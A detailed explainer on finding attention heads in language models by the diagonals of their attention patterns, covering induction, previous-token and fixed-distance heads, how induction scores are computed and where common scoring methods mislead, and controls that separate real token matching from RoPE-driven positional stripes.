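# Finding attention heads by the diagonals of their attention patterns, and what attention weights do and do not show

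## What an attention head does and why its pattern shows diagonals

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It moves information from one place in a text to another. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. Some heads in trained models follow simple rules, such as "attend to the previous token". A rule like this produces a straight diagonal line in the head's attention pattern, a table of numbers that the model computes every time it runs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover the algorithms inside trained networks, use these lines to find the heads. The best-known example is the induction head, which continues repeated sequences.

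A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of about 50,000 entries. For each numbered position in the sequence, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream. It starts as a learned vector for the token, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. In GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model used in a lot of interpretability work, this vector has 768 entries, and there are 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, according to Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at each position into logits, which are raw scores for the candidate next tokens before conversion to probabilities.

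Each layer has an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The MLP works on each position separately, so only attention moves information between positions. Any information from earlier text that the model uses to predict the next token must therefore pass through at least one attention head.

### From queries and keys to an output

At each position *i*, the head multiplies the residual-stream vector $x_i$ by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. In GPT-2 Small, each of these three vectors has 64 entries. Very loosely, the query describes what sort of position to read from, the key describes what sort of position *i* is, and the value holds the content that can be read from it.

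The head then takes the dot product of the query at *i* with the key at every position *j*, and divides by $\sqrt{d}$, where *d* is the number of entries in each query or key vector. It divides because dot products tend to be larger when the vectors have more entries. If the entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance *d*, so at *d* = 64 a typical product is around 8 in size. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such large inputs would make the gradients of the next step, the softmax, too small for training.

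In a model that generates text from left to right, position *i* must not draw on later positions, because they hold the tokens that the model is learning to predict. A causal mask therefore sets every score with *j* > *i* to −∞. The softmax then exponentiates the scores in each row and divides each result by the sum of the results, so that the weights in a row add up to 1. If position 3 has scores of 2, 5 and 1 for positions 1, 2 and 3, the weights are 0.047, 0.936 and 0.017. Position 2 gets nearly all the attention with a lead of only three points, which is how a pattern can look almost black and white.

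Finally the head averages the value vectors with these weights, multiplies the average by a fourth matrix $W_O$, and adds the result to the residual stream at position *i*. With the queries and keys stacked as the rows of *Q* and *K*:

$$A = \operatorname{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}} + M\right), \qquad h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here *M* is the mask (0 where *j* ≤ *i*, −∞ elsewhere), $h_i$ is the head's output at position *i*, and *A* is the attention pattern. In *A*, position *i* (the row) reads from position *j* (the column).

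The heads in a layer run in parallel. In the original description, the model joins their results end to end and multiplies them by one large matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out that this is the same as giving each head its own $W_O$ and adding the outputs, so a researcher can study or remove one head without changing the layer's other heads.

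Elhage and colleagues also regrouped the four matrices into two pairs. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ affect the result only through the product $W_Q^{\top} W_K$, which takes a reading position and a source position and returns a score. This is the QK circuit, and it decides where the head attends. $W_V$ and $W_O$ likewise matter only through $W_O W_V$, the OV circuit, which decides what the head writes once it attends somewhere. (Strictly, the 2021 paper traces both circuits all the way from tokens to tokens and so includes the model's first and last matrices. The shorter usage is that of Nanda's glossary.)

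The separation has visible side effects. Suppose a head attends from "in" and from "at" back to an earlier "keep", to help with the phrases "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". What it writes depends only on "keep", not on the word it writes to, so it has to make both "mind" and "bay" more likely in both places. The model then becomes a little more likely to produce "keep in bay". Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this kind in models with a single attention layer. They also illustrated the separation with a thought experiment in which one runs a model, saves all its attention patterns, then runs it again with those patterns fixed. If the model has no MLPs, and one ignores the rescaling of vectors between layers, the logits of the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, because everything nonlinear was in the choice of where to attend.

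### Diagonals and vertical lines

The two idealised patterns below are for an input of five tokens, with dots for zeros. The head on the left always attends one position back, and the head on the right always attends to the first token.

```
     one position back          first token

      1  2  3  4  5            1  2  3  4  5
  1   1  .  .  .  .        1   1  .  .  .  .
  2   1  .  .  .  .        2   1  .  .  .  .
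  3   .  1  .  .  .        3   1  .  .  .  .
  4   .  .  1  .  .        4   1  .  .  .  .
  5   .  .  .  1  .        5   1  .  .  .  .
```

Each step down the rows moves the reading position one step to the right. Under the rule "*d* positions back", the position it reads from also moves one step to the right, so the large entries sit at row *i*, column *i* − *d*, and form a diagonal at offset −*d*. Under a rule that names one fixed position, the column stays the same and the large entries form a vertical line. The top row of the left-hand pattern is an exception because the mask lets position 1 attend only to itself. In general, the first *d* rows have no position *d* places back, so the diagonal has *n* − *d* entries in a pattern of *n* tokens.

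*WavePrune* (2026) defines a head as slash-dominant at lag Δ, with tolerances ε and η, if at least a fraction 1 − η of the *n* − Δ available rows put a weight of 1 − ε or more on the diagonal. With both tolerances at 0.1, at least nine in ten of these rows must give the diagonal at least 0.9 of their attention. This is stricter than Nanda's glossary, which uses "previous-token head" for any head that mainly attends one position back. The glossary's example, a head with 0.8 on the previous token and 0.2 on the current one, would not count as slash-dominant at these tolerances.

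In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) found both diagonals and vertical lines in the attention patterns of BERT, a Google model with 144 heads and no causal mask, so its heads attend forwards as well as backwards. To sort the patterns, they labelled about 400 by hand and trained a small image classifier on them, which reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.86. The diagonals came from attention to the previous or the next token. The vertical lines fell almost entirely on the special tokens that BERT's input format places at the start of the input and after each sentence, not on linguistically meaningful words, as the researchers had thought they might. Depending on the task, at most 32% to 61% of the patterns had no distinct shape, and the rest were blocks within a sentence or lines.

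An attention sink is a position that receives much attention regardless of the text. In left-to-right models it is usually the first position, and a head can put its attention there when no other position has useful information.

To produce a diagonal, the score has to depend almost entirely on the distance *i* − *j*, which the model's position encoding makes possible. Vaswani and colleagues added sine and cosine waves to the token vectors. For any fixed distance, the encoding of the later position is a linear function of the encoding of the earlier one, and they chose the waves hoping this would make it easy for heads to learn to attend by relative position. Many current models instead use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates pairs of entries in each query and key by angles proportional to the position. Rotating two vectors by the same angle leaves their dot product unchanged,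 so the positions affect the score only through their difference.

That alone would not produce a diagonal, because queries and keys also vary with the text. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, looked at heads with strong diagonals in three open models and found that, before the rotation, their queries at different positions point in almost the same direction, and so do their keys. What is left of the score is a sum of waves in the distance:

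$$\text{score}(i,j) = \sum_{l} A_l \cos\big(\theta_l\,(i-j) + \varphi_l\big)$$

The frequencies $\theta_l$ come from RoPE, and the amplitudes $A_l$ and phases $\varphi_l$ barely change from token to token. The head has its diagonal at the distance Δ where the faster waves peak together. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the three models, Cheng and colleagues show heads with diagonals at offsets of 0, 1 and 2, and others that attend more than 500 positions back. The diagonals persisted on randomly generated prompts, as expected if the text has almost no effect on them.

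*Why Attention Patterns Exist* (2026) reaches a similar explanation through a theorem. If neighbouring queries differ by at most ε, and so do neighbouring keys, then one step along a diagonal changes the score by at most a constant times ε. This explains why a stripe keeps its brightness along its length, but predicting which stripe will be bright requires something like the sum of waves. How training produces such heads is less completely explained. The proof by Cheng and colleagues covers a shallow transformer without MLPs on a regression task, and for the large models they rely on measurement.

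### Diagonals from matching tokens: the induction algorithm

An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, at whatever distance that is, and raises that token's logit. This rule is usually written [A][B] … [A] → [B]. If "James Bond" occurred earlier and the current token is "James", the head raises the logit of "Bond". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, explain the name by analogy with inductive reasoning, since B followed A once and may well do so again. The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never appeared together in the training data, so a table of memorised word pairs could not replace it.

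No single head can do this from the tokens alone. Each attention score compares only two positions, and in the first layer the vector at B's position contains the token B and perhaps a position number, but no record that A came just before. Two heads in different layers can do it together. Suppose A is at position 2, B is at position 3 and the second A is at position 7.

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from position 3 to position 2. Its OV circuit writes the identity of A into the residual stream at position 3, which now carries a mark that amounts to "preceded by A".
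2. In a later layer, the induction head forms its query at position 7 from the token A. Its keys pick up the marks and not the tokens themselves. The query matches the key at position 3, and the head attends there.
3. The induction head's OV circuit reads the token B at position 3 and writes to position 7 a vector that raises the logit of B.

Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the earlier head's output enters the later head through its keys. They worked it out in two-layer models without MLPs, and they found no induction heads in one-layer models. The mechanism needs at least two heads, but it can involve more. After discovering a bug in their software, they corrected the paper to say that two of the induction heads in their example also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

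Models that keep position numbers in the residual stream can use a second method. A duplicate-token head, which attends to an earlier occurrence of the current token, attends from the second A to the first and copies the first A's position. The later head uses this copied position in its query to attend one position after the first A.

On ordinary text the matches of an induction head fall at irregular distances and draw no line. If a researcher repeats a block of tokens, every match lies at the same distance. This is the idealised pattern for a block of four:

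```
      A  B  C  D  A  B  C  D
  A   1  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
  B   1  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
  C   1  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
  D   1  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
  A   .  1  .  .  .  .  .  .
  B   .  .  1  .  .  .  .  .
  C   .  .  .  1  .  .  .  .
  D   .  .  .  .  1  .  .  .
```

In the first copy, no token has occurred before, so the head attends to the first position, as the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues studied did when there was no match. In the second copy, the head attends three positions back from each token, which produces a diagonal, and the mean weight along that diagonal is the induction score. A head that always attends three positions back, regardless of the tokens, would produce the same diagonal in the second copy.

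Looking for diagonals is a quick way to find heads that may carry out a given algorithm. To learn whether the model depends on one of these heads, researchers use ablation. They replace the head's output with zero or with its average and see what changes.

Attention weights show only part of what a head does. Vaswani and colleagues thought that attention might make models easier to interpret, and the induction circuit partly supports this, since the later head attends directly to the token it is about to copy. The earlier head's pattern is a stripe one place below the main diagonal, which doesn't show that another head depends on its output. Nanda's glossary also describes anti-induction heads, which have the same attention pattern as induction heads but lower the logit of the attended token.

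## Computing diagonal scores on repeated random tokens

A diagonal score is the mean weight along one diagonal of a head's attention pattern. Computing it for every head in a model takes five steps.

1. Sample *N* different tokens at random from the vocabulary, leaving out special tokens such as the marker for the start of a text.
2. Write the same *N* tokens again after them, and put a start token in front if the model saw one in training.
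3. Run the model on this sequence and store the attention pattern of every head.
4. In each pattern, take the diagonal at the offset that matches the algorithm in question.
5. Average the entries for the positions where the algorithm should apply, then average over a batch of such sequences.

Neel Nanda's *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* demonstrates the search on GPT-2 Small, using ten blocks of 50 tokens, each written twice. The notebook is part of TransformerLens, his open-source library for inspecting language models. The search takes one run of the model and about ten lines of code, but several details affect the result.

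### Choosing the tokens

On ordinary text, a head can attend to the right position without using repetition. After "James", a head might attend to an earlier "Bond" because "Bond" is a likely next word, whether or not "James" came before that "Bond". Olsson and colleagues chose random tokens to rule out such simple copying heads. In a random block, no token is a likely continuation of any other, so a head that consistently attends to the right position must be using either the repetition or a fixed distance.

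Random tokens also show whether the model continues repeated sequences at all. Nanda draws his tokens from 9,000 candidates. In the first copy, no model can achieve an average loss (the negative log-probability of the correct token) below ln 9,000, or about 9.1, because the earlier tokens don't help predict the next one. A model that can copy should have a much lower loss in the second copy. Nanda's plot of GPT-2 Small's loss by position shows a sharp drop at the halfway point.

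The tokens in a block should all be different. If a token occurs twice, an induction head may split its attention between the tokens that follow each occurrence, although only one of them lies on the diagonal. Nanda's code samples tokens with replacement, so about one block in eight contains a repeated token, but this hardly changes an average over ten blocks of 50 tokens.

Accidental repeats are a more serious problem when the set of tokens is small. *Induction Heads in Gemma 7B* (2024), a tutorial for the open-source library Penzai, uses 20 random digits written twice, because Google's Gemma model tends to get confused by token ids drawn uniformly at random. With only ten digits to choose from, each copy must contain repeats. In the first copy, many of the highest-scoring heads already attended weakly from a 1 to the 9 that had followed an earlier 1. Most of the promising heads did not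 start to attend along the diagonal until one or two tokens into the second copy. The tutorial conjectures that the accidental repeats delayed them until there was better evidence of copying.

Researchers differ in which tokens they leave out. Olsson and colleagues excluded the most common and least common ones. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) describes sampling from the middle of the vocabulary to avoid special tokens.

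Very short blocks give high scores by chance. A head that spreads its attention evenly over all available positions scores an average of 0.16 over the second copy at *N* = 4, and 0.014 at *N* = 50. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports a simulation of random attention for models with very short contexts. To count as above random at the 1% level, a weight had to reach 0.72 with a context of 4 tokens and 0.16 with 16 tokens.

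The start token matters because many heads use it as an attention sink. Olsson and colleagues put one in front of their repeated sequences but forgot to do so in a separate test of copying. They report that without it, some heads that did match prefixes on real text got anomalously low scores on the test sequences. Nanda warns that the small models he trained will probably break without a start token, though his GPT-2 demonstration doesn't use one.

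### Storing the attention pattern

Much of the software that runs language models never stores an attention pattern, which has *n*² entries per head for *n* tokens. To save time and memory, a fused implementation combines the softmax with the weighted average of the values, processing the pattern in small pieces and keeping only the head's output. A reply in the PyTorch forum thread *Causal masking hint* suggests that this is probably why PyTorch has to use a slower method when a user asks for the weights.

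A researcher who wants the patterns must therefore switch off the fused code. The forum user John6666 (2025) noted in *GPT2Model model output inconsistency between different transformers versions* that Hugging Face's transformers library now defaults to a fused method called SDPA (scaled dot-product attention). *Help me understand output_attentions*, a thread on the same forum about the speech model Whisper, says that neither SDPA nor the similar FlashAttention can return attention weights. The "eager" implementation, which computes the matrix explicitly, can return them.

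In TransformerLens, a single command runs the model and keeps all its internal values, including one array of attention patterns per layer, indexed by head, reading position and source position. For GPT-2 Small and a sequence of 100 tokens, the patterns contain 1.44 million weights, which fit easily in memory. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, used a block of 1,000 common tokens. Repeating the block once makes a sequence of 2,000 tokens, which gives about 4 billion weights in Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 1,024 heads. For patterns this large, it is better to attach a function, called a hook, to each layer. The hook averages the weights on the diagonal as soon as the layer has computed its patterns, so only one number per head stays in memory.

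### Choosing the offset

For a block of *N* tokens written twice with nothing in between, the diagonals are as follows. The last column assumes there is no start token.

| Offset | What the head attends to | Type of head | Entries on the diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the current token | current-token head | 2*N* |
| −1 | the token just before | previous-token head | 2*N* − 1 |
| −*N* | the earlier occurrence of the current token | duplicate-token head | *N* |
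| −(*N* − 1) | the token after that earlier occurrence | induction head | *N* + 1 |

With blocks of 50 tokens, the induction diagonal is at −49 and the duplicate-token diagonal is at −50. Only these two scores need a repeated input. For the previous-token score, Olsson and colleagues averaged the attention weights on the diagonal at −1 for a passage of ordinary training text.

Since the scores come from the same patterns, computing them together takes little extra computation. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this for the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small and then shuffled a stretch of about 30% of the tokens in ordinary text. After the shuffle, heads with high induction scores tended to spread their attention more widely than other heads did (a rank correlation of 0.61 between the score and the change in entropy). The correlation was −0.67 for the previous-token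 score and 0.56 for the duplicate-token score. These correlations are pooled, but they suggest that the previous-token and induction scores pick out heads that respond differently to the same text.

Any token placed between the two copies changes the offsets. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) describes a test with a separator token there, which moves every earlier occurrence one position further away. The induction diagonal then lies at −*N*, where the duplicate-token diagonal would be without a separator. The paper uses "anti-induction" for attention to the earlier occurrence itself, but Nanda's glossary uses the term differently.

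The published definitions can also mislead. Olsson and colleagues divide the induction rule into prefix matching (where the head attends) and copying (which logit it raises), and they define an induction head as one that shows both on repeated random tokens. The diagonal measures only prefix matching. Their appendix describes the score as the average attention to "the tokens that preceded the same token in earlier repeats". Read literally, this means that the second B in A B C D A B C D should attend to the first A, at offset −5. Under their scheme [A][B] … [A] → [B], it should attend to C, at offset −3. The paper's change log shows that an earlier version had the correct wording, "tokens that were preceded by the current token", and that a correction in September 2022 replaced it.

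One programmer who reimplemented the test published an account of getting the offset wrong. His first version averaged the weights from position *q* to position *q* − *N*, which is the duplicate-token diagonal. Even so, he claimed in the description he released with the code that it had recovered all five induction heads reported in GPT-2 Small by earlier work. His automated tests passed because he had written them from the same wrong formula. He noticed the mistake about two hours later, when he tried to explain the calculation in prose.

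With the correct offset and *N* = 32, the same five heads ranked highest, scoring between 0.81 and 0.93, and the next head scored 0.55. So agreement with a published list was evidently a weak check on the formula. He then added a better check, a made-up pattern with all its attention on the wrong diagonal, which must score zero.

### Averaging the right entries

The diagram below marks the cells that matter when the input is A B C D A B C D, with *N* = 4 and positions numbered from 0.

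```
          0  1  2  3  4  5  6  7
          A  B  C  D  A  B  C  D
  0  A    .
  1  B    .  .
  2  C    .  .  .
  3  D    x  .  .  .
  4  A    d  i  .  .  .
  5  B    .  d  i  .  .  .
  6  C    .  .  d  i  .  .  .
  7  D    .  .  .  d  e  .  .  .
```

  d = duplicate token    i = induction
  x = first copy, not a match    e = last query
```

The second A is at position 4, and the token after the first A is the B at position 1, so the induction offset is 1 − 4 = −3. The five entries on the diagonal at −3 are x, the three cells marked i, and e. Cell x connects the first D to the first A. D has not occurred earlier in the sequence, so an induction head has nothing to match, and attention in x is not evidence of induction.

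Suppose a head attends only to position 0. Its weight is 1 in cell x and 0 in the other four cells, so the mean over the whole diagonal is 0.20. The mean over the second-copy rows alone is 0, which is the correct score for a head whose attention doesn't depend on the repetition.

A start token shifts both copies by one position, so the distance between them doesn't change and the offset is still −3. But the sequence now has nine tokens, so the diagonal has six entries, two of which belong to the first copy. One connects the first C to the start token, and the other the first D to the first A. The head that attends only to position 0 now scores 1/6, or about 0.17, on the whole diagonal, and still 0 on the second copy.

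The error can also go the other way. A perfect induction head that attends to position 0 whenever it finds no match scores 1 on the whole diagonal without a start token and 5/6 with one, though its behaviour in the second copy is identical. Averaging only over the second copy avoids both errors:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q=N}^{2N-1} A_{q,\;q-(N-1)}$$

Here *q* is the reading position, or query, in a sequence without a start token. With a start token, *q* runs from *N* + 1 to 2*N*. In PyTorch, one can get this by dropping the first entry of the diagonal, or the first two if there is a start token:

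```
stripe = pattern.diagonal(dim1=-2, dim2=-1, offset=1-N)
score  = stripe[..., 1:].mean(-1)    # 2: with a start token
```

The demonstration in TransformerLens averages the whole diagonal. This diagonal starts one row before the second copy, contrary to a comment in the code that it has entries only for the second copy. At *N* = 50 the extra entry is one of 51, so it can change a score by at most about 0.02. This wouldn't affect the head that stands out in Nanda's heatmap, head 5 in layer 5, but it could matter for a low cut-off or a short block.

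Some scores include the last query, marked e in the diagram, and others leave it out. The final D attends to the A at position 4, which followed the earlier D, so it fits the definition of induction. But this A belongs to the second copy, and the input has no next token to check the model's prediction against. Bajaj and colleagues leave the last query out and divide by *N* − 1, while Penzai includes it. The two versions differ by at most 1/*N*.

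*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) computes the score from only the part of the attention pattern where second-copy rows meet first-copy columns. There, the induction diagonal is one place to the right of the main diagonal and has *N* − 1 entries, which leaves out the first-copy cell and the last query. The length of the repeated block varies at random between 8 and 20 tokens, and the score is averaged over 100 sequences.

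The number of copies also affects the scale of the score. Olsson and colleagues repeated a block of 25 tokens four times and averaged over ten such sequences. A token in the fourth copy has three earlier occurrences, so its row has three correct entries that share a total weight of at most 1. If every correct entry is averaged separately, as they describe, even a perfect induction head scores only 0.5. Summing the correct entries in each row before averaging would give a maximum of 1, as with two copies. A score of 0.4 can therefore mean different things in different papers.

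### Matching a template instead of a diagonal

A diagonal is useful only when all the matches lie at the same distance. TransformerLens also has a head detector that works for any text, and *Coverage for transformer_lens/head_detector.py* (2026) contains its source code. The detector builds a template *T*, a matrix of the same size as the attention pattern, with a 1 wherever a head of the chosen type should attend. For duplicate-token heads, it puts a 1 wherever a token equals an earlier one. For induction heads, it moves these 1s one column to the right. On A B C D A B C D, this marks the three cells i and the cell e, and leaves out x. If a token occurs twice within a block, the template includes the extra matches too.

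The detector then compares the pattern with the template in one of two ways. For a sequence of *n* tokens:

$$\text{mul} = \frac{\sum_{ij} A_{ij}T_{ij}}{\sum_{ij} A_{ij}}, \qquad \text{abs} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{ij}\left|A_{ij}-T_{ij}\right|$$

The default measure, "mul", is the share of the head's total attention that falls on the template. The total includes the rows of the first copy, where the induction template is empty. With a start token and *N* = 4, a perfect induction head puts 4 of its 9 units of attention on the template and scores 0.44. The maximum approaches 0.5 as the repeated block gets longer. A cut-off chosen for the diagonal mean would therefore be far too strict for "mul".

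The "abs" measure lowers a head's score by the differences between its attention pattern and the template, entry by entry. According to the documentation for TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.head_detector* module, "mul" is probably better for quick exploration and "abs" for precise work. This is because a template for "abs" can contain fractions. If a researcher predicts a weight of 0.2 on one position and 0.8 on another, "abs" gives a higher score to a head that matches those proportions, while "mul" gives the same score for any split between the two positions.

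For induction heads on distinct tokens, "mul" and "abs" give the same ranking. A second-copy row with weight *a* on its target differs from the template by 1 − *a* at the target and by another 1 − *a* elsewhere, for a total of 2 − 2*a*. Every other row has an empty template and differs by exactly 1. Adding these up gives abs = 2 × mul − *N*/*n*, so a head with a higher "mul" score also has a higher "abs" score. "abs" also cannot reach 1 here, although the documentation describes 1 as a perfect match.

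The exclude_bos option ignores attention to the first position, and the two measures give different results when it is on. The table gives the scores for three imaginary heads on a start token followed by A B C D A B C D. In the first copy, all three heads attend only to the start token. In the second copy, they put the stated weight on the induction target and the rest on the start token.

| Weight on the target | Second-copy diagonal mean | mul | abs | mul, first position excluded | abs, first position excluded |
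|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | −0.44 | 1.00 | 0.56 |

With the first position excluded, "mul" measures how the head divides its remaining attention, however little remains. The third head therefore gets a perfect score even though it hardly ever attends to the target. This may suit a researcher looking for heads that are inactive most of the time, but the score doesn't measure how strongly a head attends.

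With "mul", the code sets the excluded weights to zero directly in the stored patterns, so a researcher who supplies stored patterns and reuses them later will be working with altered data. If a researcher passes a list of texts with the name of a built-in template, the function scores each text with its default settings and ignores the chosen options without a warning.

### Scores across whole models

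In *Induction Mosaic*, Nanda applied the diagonal score to about 40 open models, including GPT-2 and small models that Nanda trained for interpretability research, some without MLPs. Each model has a heatmap with layers on the horizontal axis and heads on the vertical axis, and each cell is coloured by the head's induction score. The heatmap makes it easy to see which layers contain candidate induction heads, and it can be made without any knowledge of the weights.

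The location of the high-scoring heads depends on the size of the model. In small models without MLPs, Olsson and colleagues found them in the last layer. In models with MLPs and five or six layers, they were more often in the second-to-last layer, and in models with 24 and 40 layers, most were in the first half of the layers. Tom Lieberum looked for heads with both of the defining properties in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models, using a long passage from Harry Potter with its first paragraph repeated. Most of the candidates he found were in the middle and later layers.

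Some evidence suggests that the score tracks the mechanism behind the pattern. In small models without MLPs, Olsson and colleagues found that it correlated well with a quantity computed from the weights alone, which measures how much a head's QK circuit matches the current token against what a previous-token head has written. They don't report the same check for large models.

Usually only a minority of heads score high. In Gemma 7B, Penzai shows about six heads out of 448 that attend sharply to the right token. Bajaj and colleagues report a very different pattern, in which most heads have similar scores. Their mean scores are 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.54 for Mistral-7B, with standard deviations of only 0.05 and 0.06. By their formula, a typical head in Mistral would put about half its attention on a single position out of more than a thousand. That is hard to reconcile with the many heads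 that attend to the previous token or to the start of the text. The formula may leave out some averaging or rescaling that explains the discrepancy. Until that is clear, their scores are safer to use for ranking heads within one model than as absolute levels of attention.

Researchers also use the score to follow a head through training or to rule out an explanation. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* uses it to mark the period in which an induction head forms, from the score's first sharp rise until it levels off at 0.4 to 0.5. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* uses it to study "opinion heads", which respond to a cue that names an answer, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An ordinary induction head might respond the same way by copying the named answer, so the researchers scored every head on a start token followed by 50 random tokens written twice. They concluded from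 these scores and a separate test of copying that the opinion heads are not induction heads.

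## Ruling out false matches and setting a cut-off

A head can get a high induction score without comparing any tokens. A head that always attends *N* − 1 positions back gets a perfect score on a block of *N* random tokens written twice. Other heads get a small score because they spread their attention over many positions. A researcher needs a way to recognise fixed-distance heads and a cut-off that separates real matches from chance.

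### How a head attends at a fixed distance

The rotations of RoPE make fixed-distance heads possible. Each pair of entries in a query or key can be drawn as an arrow in a plane, which RoPE turns according to the token's position. Suppose that in one pair the query's arrow has length *a* and angle α before the turn, and the key's arrow has length *b* and angle β. If the pair turns by θ radians per position, the query at position *i* ends up at angle α + θ*i* and the key at position *j* at angle β + θ*j*. The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them, so this pair contributes

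$$ab\,\cos\big(\theta\,(i-j) + \alpha - \beta\big)$$

Adding up the pairs gives the sum of waves that Cheng and colleagues use to explain diagonals. Each wave has amplitude *ab* and phase α − β, so the waves barely change from token to token as long as the queries and keys barely change.

Such a sum can be larger at one distance than at any other. For example, three pairs could turn by 1, 0.5 and 0.1 radians per position, each producing a wave of amplitude 1, with the phases chosen so that all three waves peak at distance 3.

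| Distance | θ = 1 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3.00 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.540 | 0.878 | 0.995 | 2.41 |
| 1 or 5 | −0.416 | 0.540 | 0.980 | 1.10 |
| 0 or 6 | −0.990 | 0.071 | 0.955 | 0.04 |
| 66 | 0.986 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 2.98 |

The fastest wave accounts for most of the difference in score between distance 3 and its neighbours, while the slowest hardly changes. The softmax then enlarges the gap. With amplitudes of 10 instead of 1, distance 3 scores 5.9 points higher than each neighbour and gets about 350 times as much weight.

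Cheng and colleagues tested how different frequencies contribute by leaving some pairs unrotated. Leaving fast pairs unrotated weakened the diagonals most, and leaving slow pairs unrotated weakened them least. They relate this to *Round and Round We Go!* (2025), where they say Barbero and colleagues found that models like Gemma-7B use the high frequencies for heads that attend by position and the low frequencies for content.

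To find fixed-distance heads, Cheng and colleagues ran Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 long documents, each cut to 6,000 tokens, and averaged the attention weights along each diagonal. With a cut-off of 0.1, all three models had such heads at offsets between 0 and 4. On average, a single direction in these heads accounted for more than 90% of the total squared length of either the queries or the keys. This is slightly weaker than what the formula requires, because if the keys all point the same way but the queries don't, the phases change from row to row and the peak can move.

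Diagonals also appear at distances between 500 and 5,000 in the Llama and Qwen models, for example at 804, 937 and 1,934 in Qwen. These are very faint, with an average weight of about 0.001, so nobody is likely to mistake these heads for induction heads with a score of 0.5. For comparison, a head that attended evenly to all available positions would average about 0.0004 on the diagonal at 937.

The risk is greater with short blocks, because lengths of two to five tokens put the induction diagonal at offsets from −1 to −4, where fixed-distance heads are common. At *N* = 2, every previous-token head looks like a perfect induction head. There is less evidence for the usual blocks of 25 or 50 tokens, because the analysis by Cheng and colleagues covers only distances of 0 to 4 and of 500 to 5,000.

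Their description of the induction circuit as a special case of a diagonal at distance 1 can also be confusing. That diagonal belongs to the previous-token head (their "forwarding head"), not to the "feature-matching head" that finds the match. A stripe at −1 is therefore not evidence that a head does induction, though the induction circuit may depend on that head.

### Copies of a stripe at other distances

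Distance 66, in the last row of the table, is a further problem because each of the three waves has gone through almost a whole number of turns since distance 3, which brings their sum back to 2.98. With amplitudes of 10, a position with 100 earlier positions would put about 0.54 of its attention on distance 3 and 0.45 on distance 66. A test with blocks of 67 tokens would give this head an induction score of about 0.44.

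*WavePrune* calls such copies "ghost" sub-diagonals and shows them in a real model. Head 20 in the first layer of Qwen3-8B is mainly a previous-token head, but a considerable part of its attention goes to diagonals further back. The paper also proves that if all queries are identical and all keys are identical, infinitely many distances have a score as close to the maximum as one likes. The theorem doesn't limit how large these distances are. With 64 frequencies instead of three, a near-perfect copy may lie well beyond the length of any text the model will read, so the faint copies probably matter more in practice.

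Researchers disagree about whether these stripes are useful. Cheng and colleagues treat diagonals as a way for the model to pass information between tokens. *WavePrune* argues that some of them are a side effect of the rotation. Its method lets each pair contribute only up to the distance at which it completes one full turn, which removes the ghost diagonals. Without retraining, this raised the scores of four out of five models on a benchmark of long-context tasks. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 35.7 to 40.0. If the ghost diagonals were important, we would expect removing them to lower the scores. But the method also changes other heads, so the result doesn't show that removing the ghost diagonals caused the gain.

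### Two controls for fixed distance

The simplest control is to change *N*. An induction head follows the repetition, so its stripe moves from −49 to −36 when the blocks shrink from 50 tokens to 37, while the stripe of a fixed-distance head stays where it was. In the three-wave example, lengthening the blocks from 67 tokens to 68 lowers the score from 0.44 to practically zero.

The other control keeps the length but removes the repetition. The researcher runs the model on 2*N* different random tokens and averages the same entries of the attention pattern as before. An induction head now has no repeated token to match, so its stripe should vanish, while a fixed-distance head keeps its stripe.

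The table gives the expected scores for three idealised heads. In this idealisation, the induction head attends to the first position when it finds no match, and the fixed-distance head does the same when there is no position 49 places back.

| Head | *N* = 50, offset −49 | *N* = 37, offset −36 | 100 different tokens, offset −49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction head | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Always 49 positions back | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
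| Even attention to all positions | 0.014 | 0.019 | 0.014 |

Cheng and colleagues' test on random prompts was a version of the second control. They used 500 prompts of 6,000 tokens each, with every token drawn independently and uniformly from the vocabulary. At both short and long distances, the average weights on the diagonals were generally at least as high as on real text, and most heads kept more than half of their original score. An induction head would have failed this test because the few accidental repeats in such a sequence fall at irregular distances.

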